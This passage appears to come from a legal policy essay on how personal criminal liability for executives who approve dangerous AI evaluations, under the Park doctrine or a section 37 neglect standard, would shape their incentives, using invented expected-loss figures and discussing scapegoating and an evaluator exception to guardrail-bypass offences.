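Managers may respond to personal liability by refusing to approve any dangerous test. The vice-president gains little if a test prevents an attack on strangers, but she could lose her career if it goes wrong. Her risk depends on whether the law treats careful approvers more leniently. Suppose that after a break-in, prosecutors pursue half of the approvers who ignored containment and a tenth of those who insisted on a proper check, and that each executive they pursue loses $500,000 in penalties and legal costs. In the freight test, the check lowers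 the chance of a break-in from 4.9% to 0.05%, so insisting on it would lower her expected loss from $12,250 to $25.

On these invented figures, careful approvers have little reason to fear a fair rule. Real managers may fear it more than the average justifies, because an investigation can last for years even if it ends without a conviction. They could also avoid the $25 entirely by refusing the test. A company can partly offset this fear and the incentive to refuse by paying the legal costs of approvers who followed its procedure, and by requiring approvers to explain refusals as well as approvals.

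People may also avoid taking on authority. HSE warns its own staff that poorly judged prosecutions could make senior managers refuse explicit responsibility for safety. If liability followed formal titles, a developer could give a junior employee the title of approver and leave the real decisions with executives. The rules in *Park* and section 37 partly prevent this by basing liability on the power a person actually has.

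Scapegoating is harder to prevent, because prosecutors need a defendant whose role they can prove. The engineer's name is in the logs, but it may be unclear who decided that a two-page summary was enough. Prosecutors should find out who did before they charge the engineer. Honest mistakes that staff report promptly should normally stay within the company's blameless review.

Krook proposes strict liability offences for AI developers whose systems cause public harm, and offences for users who knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails. The user offences would need an exception for evaluators, who remove guardrails for a good reason. The exception could require independent evidence that the test was contained, which would give approvers a personal reason to ask for that evidence.

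For individuals, a neglect standard like section 37's suits dangerous evaluations better than liability based on authority alone. An approver can meet it by asking the questions a competent person would ask and acting on the answers. Under the rule in *Park*, she could do all of that and still face a charge, and her only defence would be that she had been powerless. The case for a stricter rule is that developers hold the records, so neglect may be hard to prove. Requiring a signed approval that lists the evidence she saw would solve much of that problem, and would also protect an approver whose staff had misled her.
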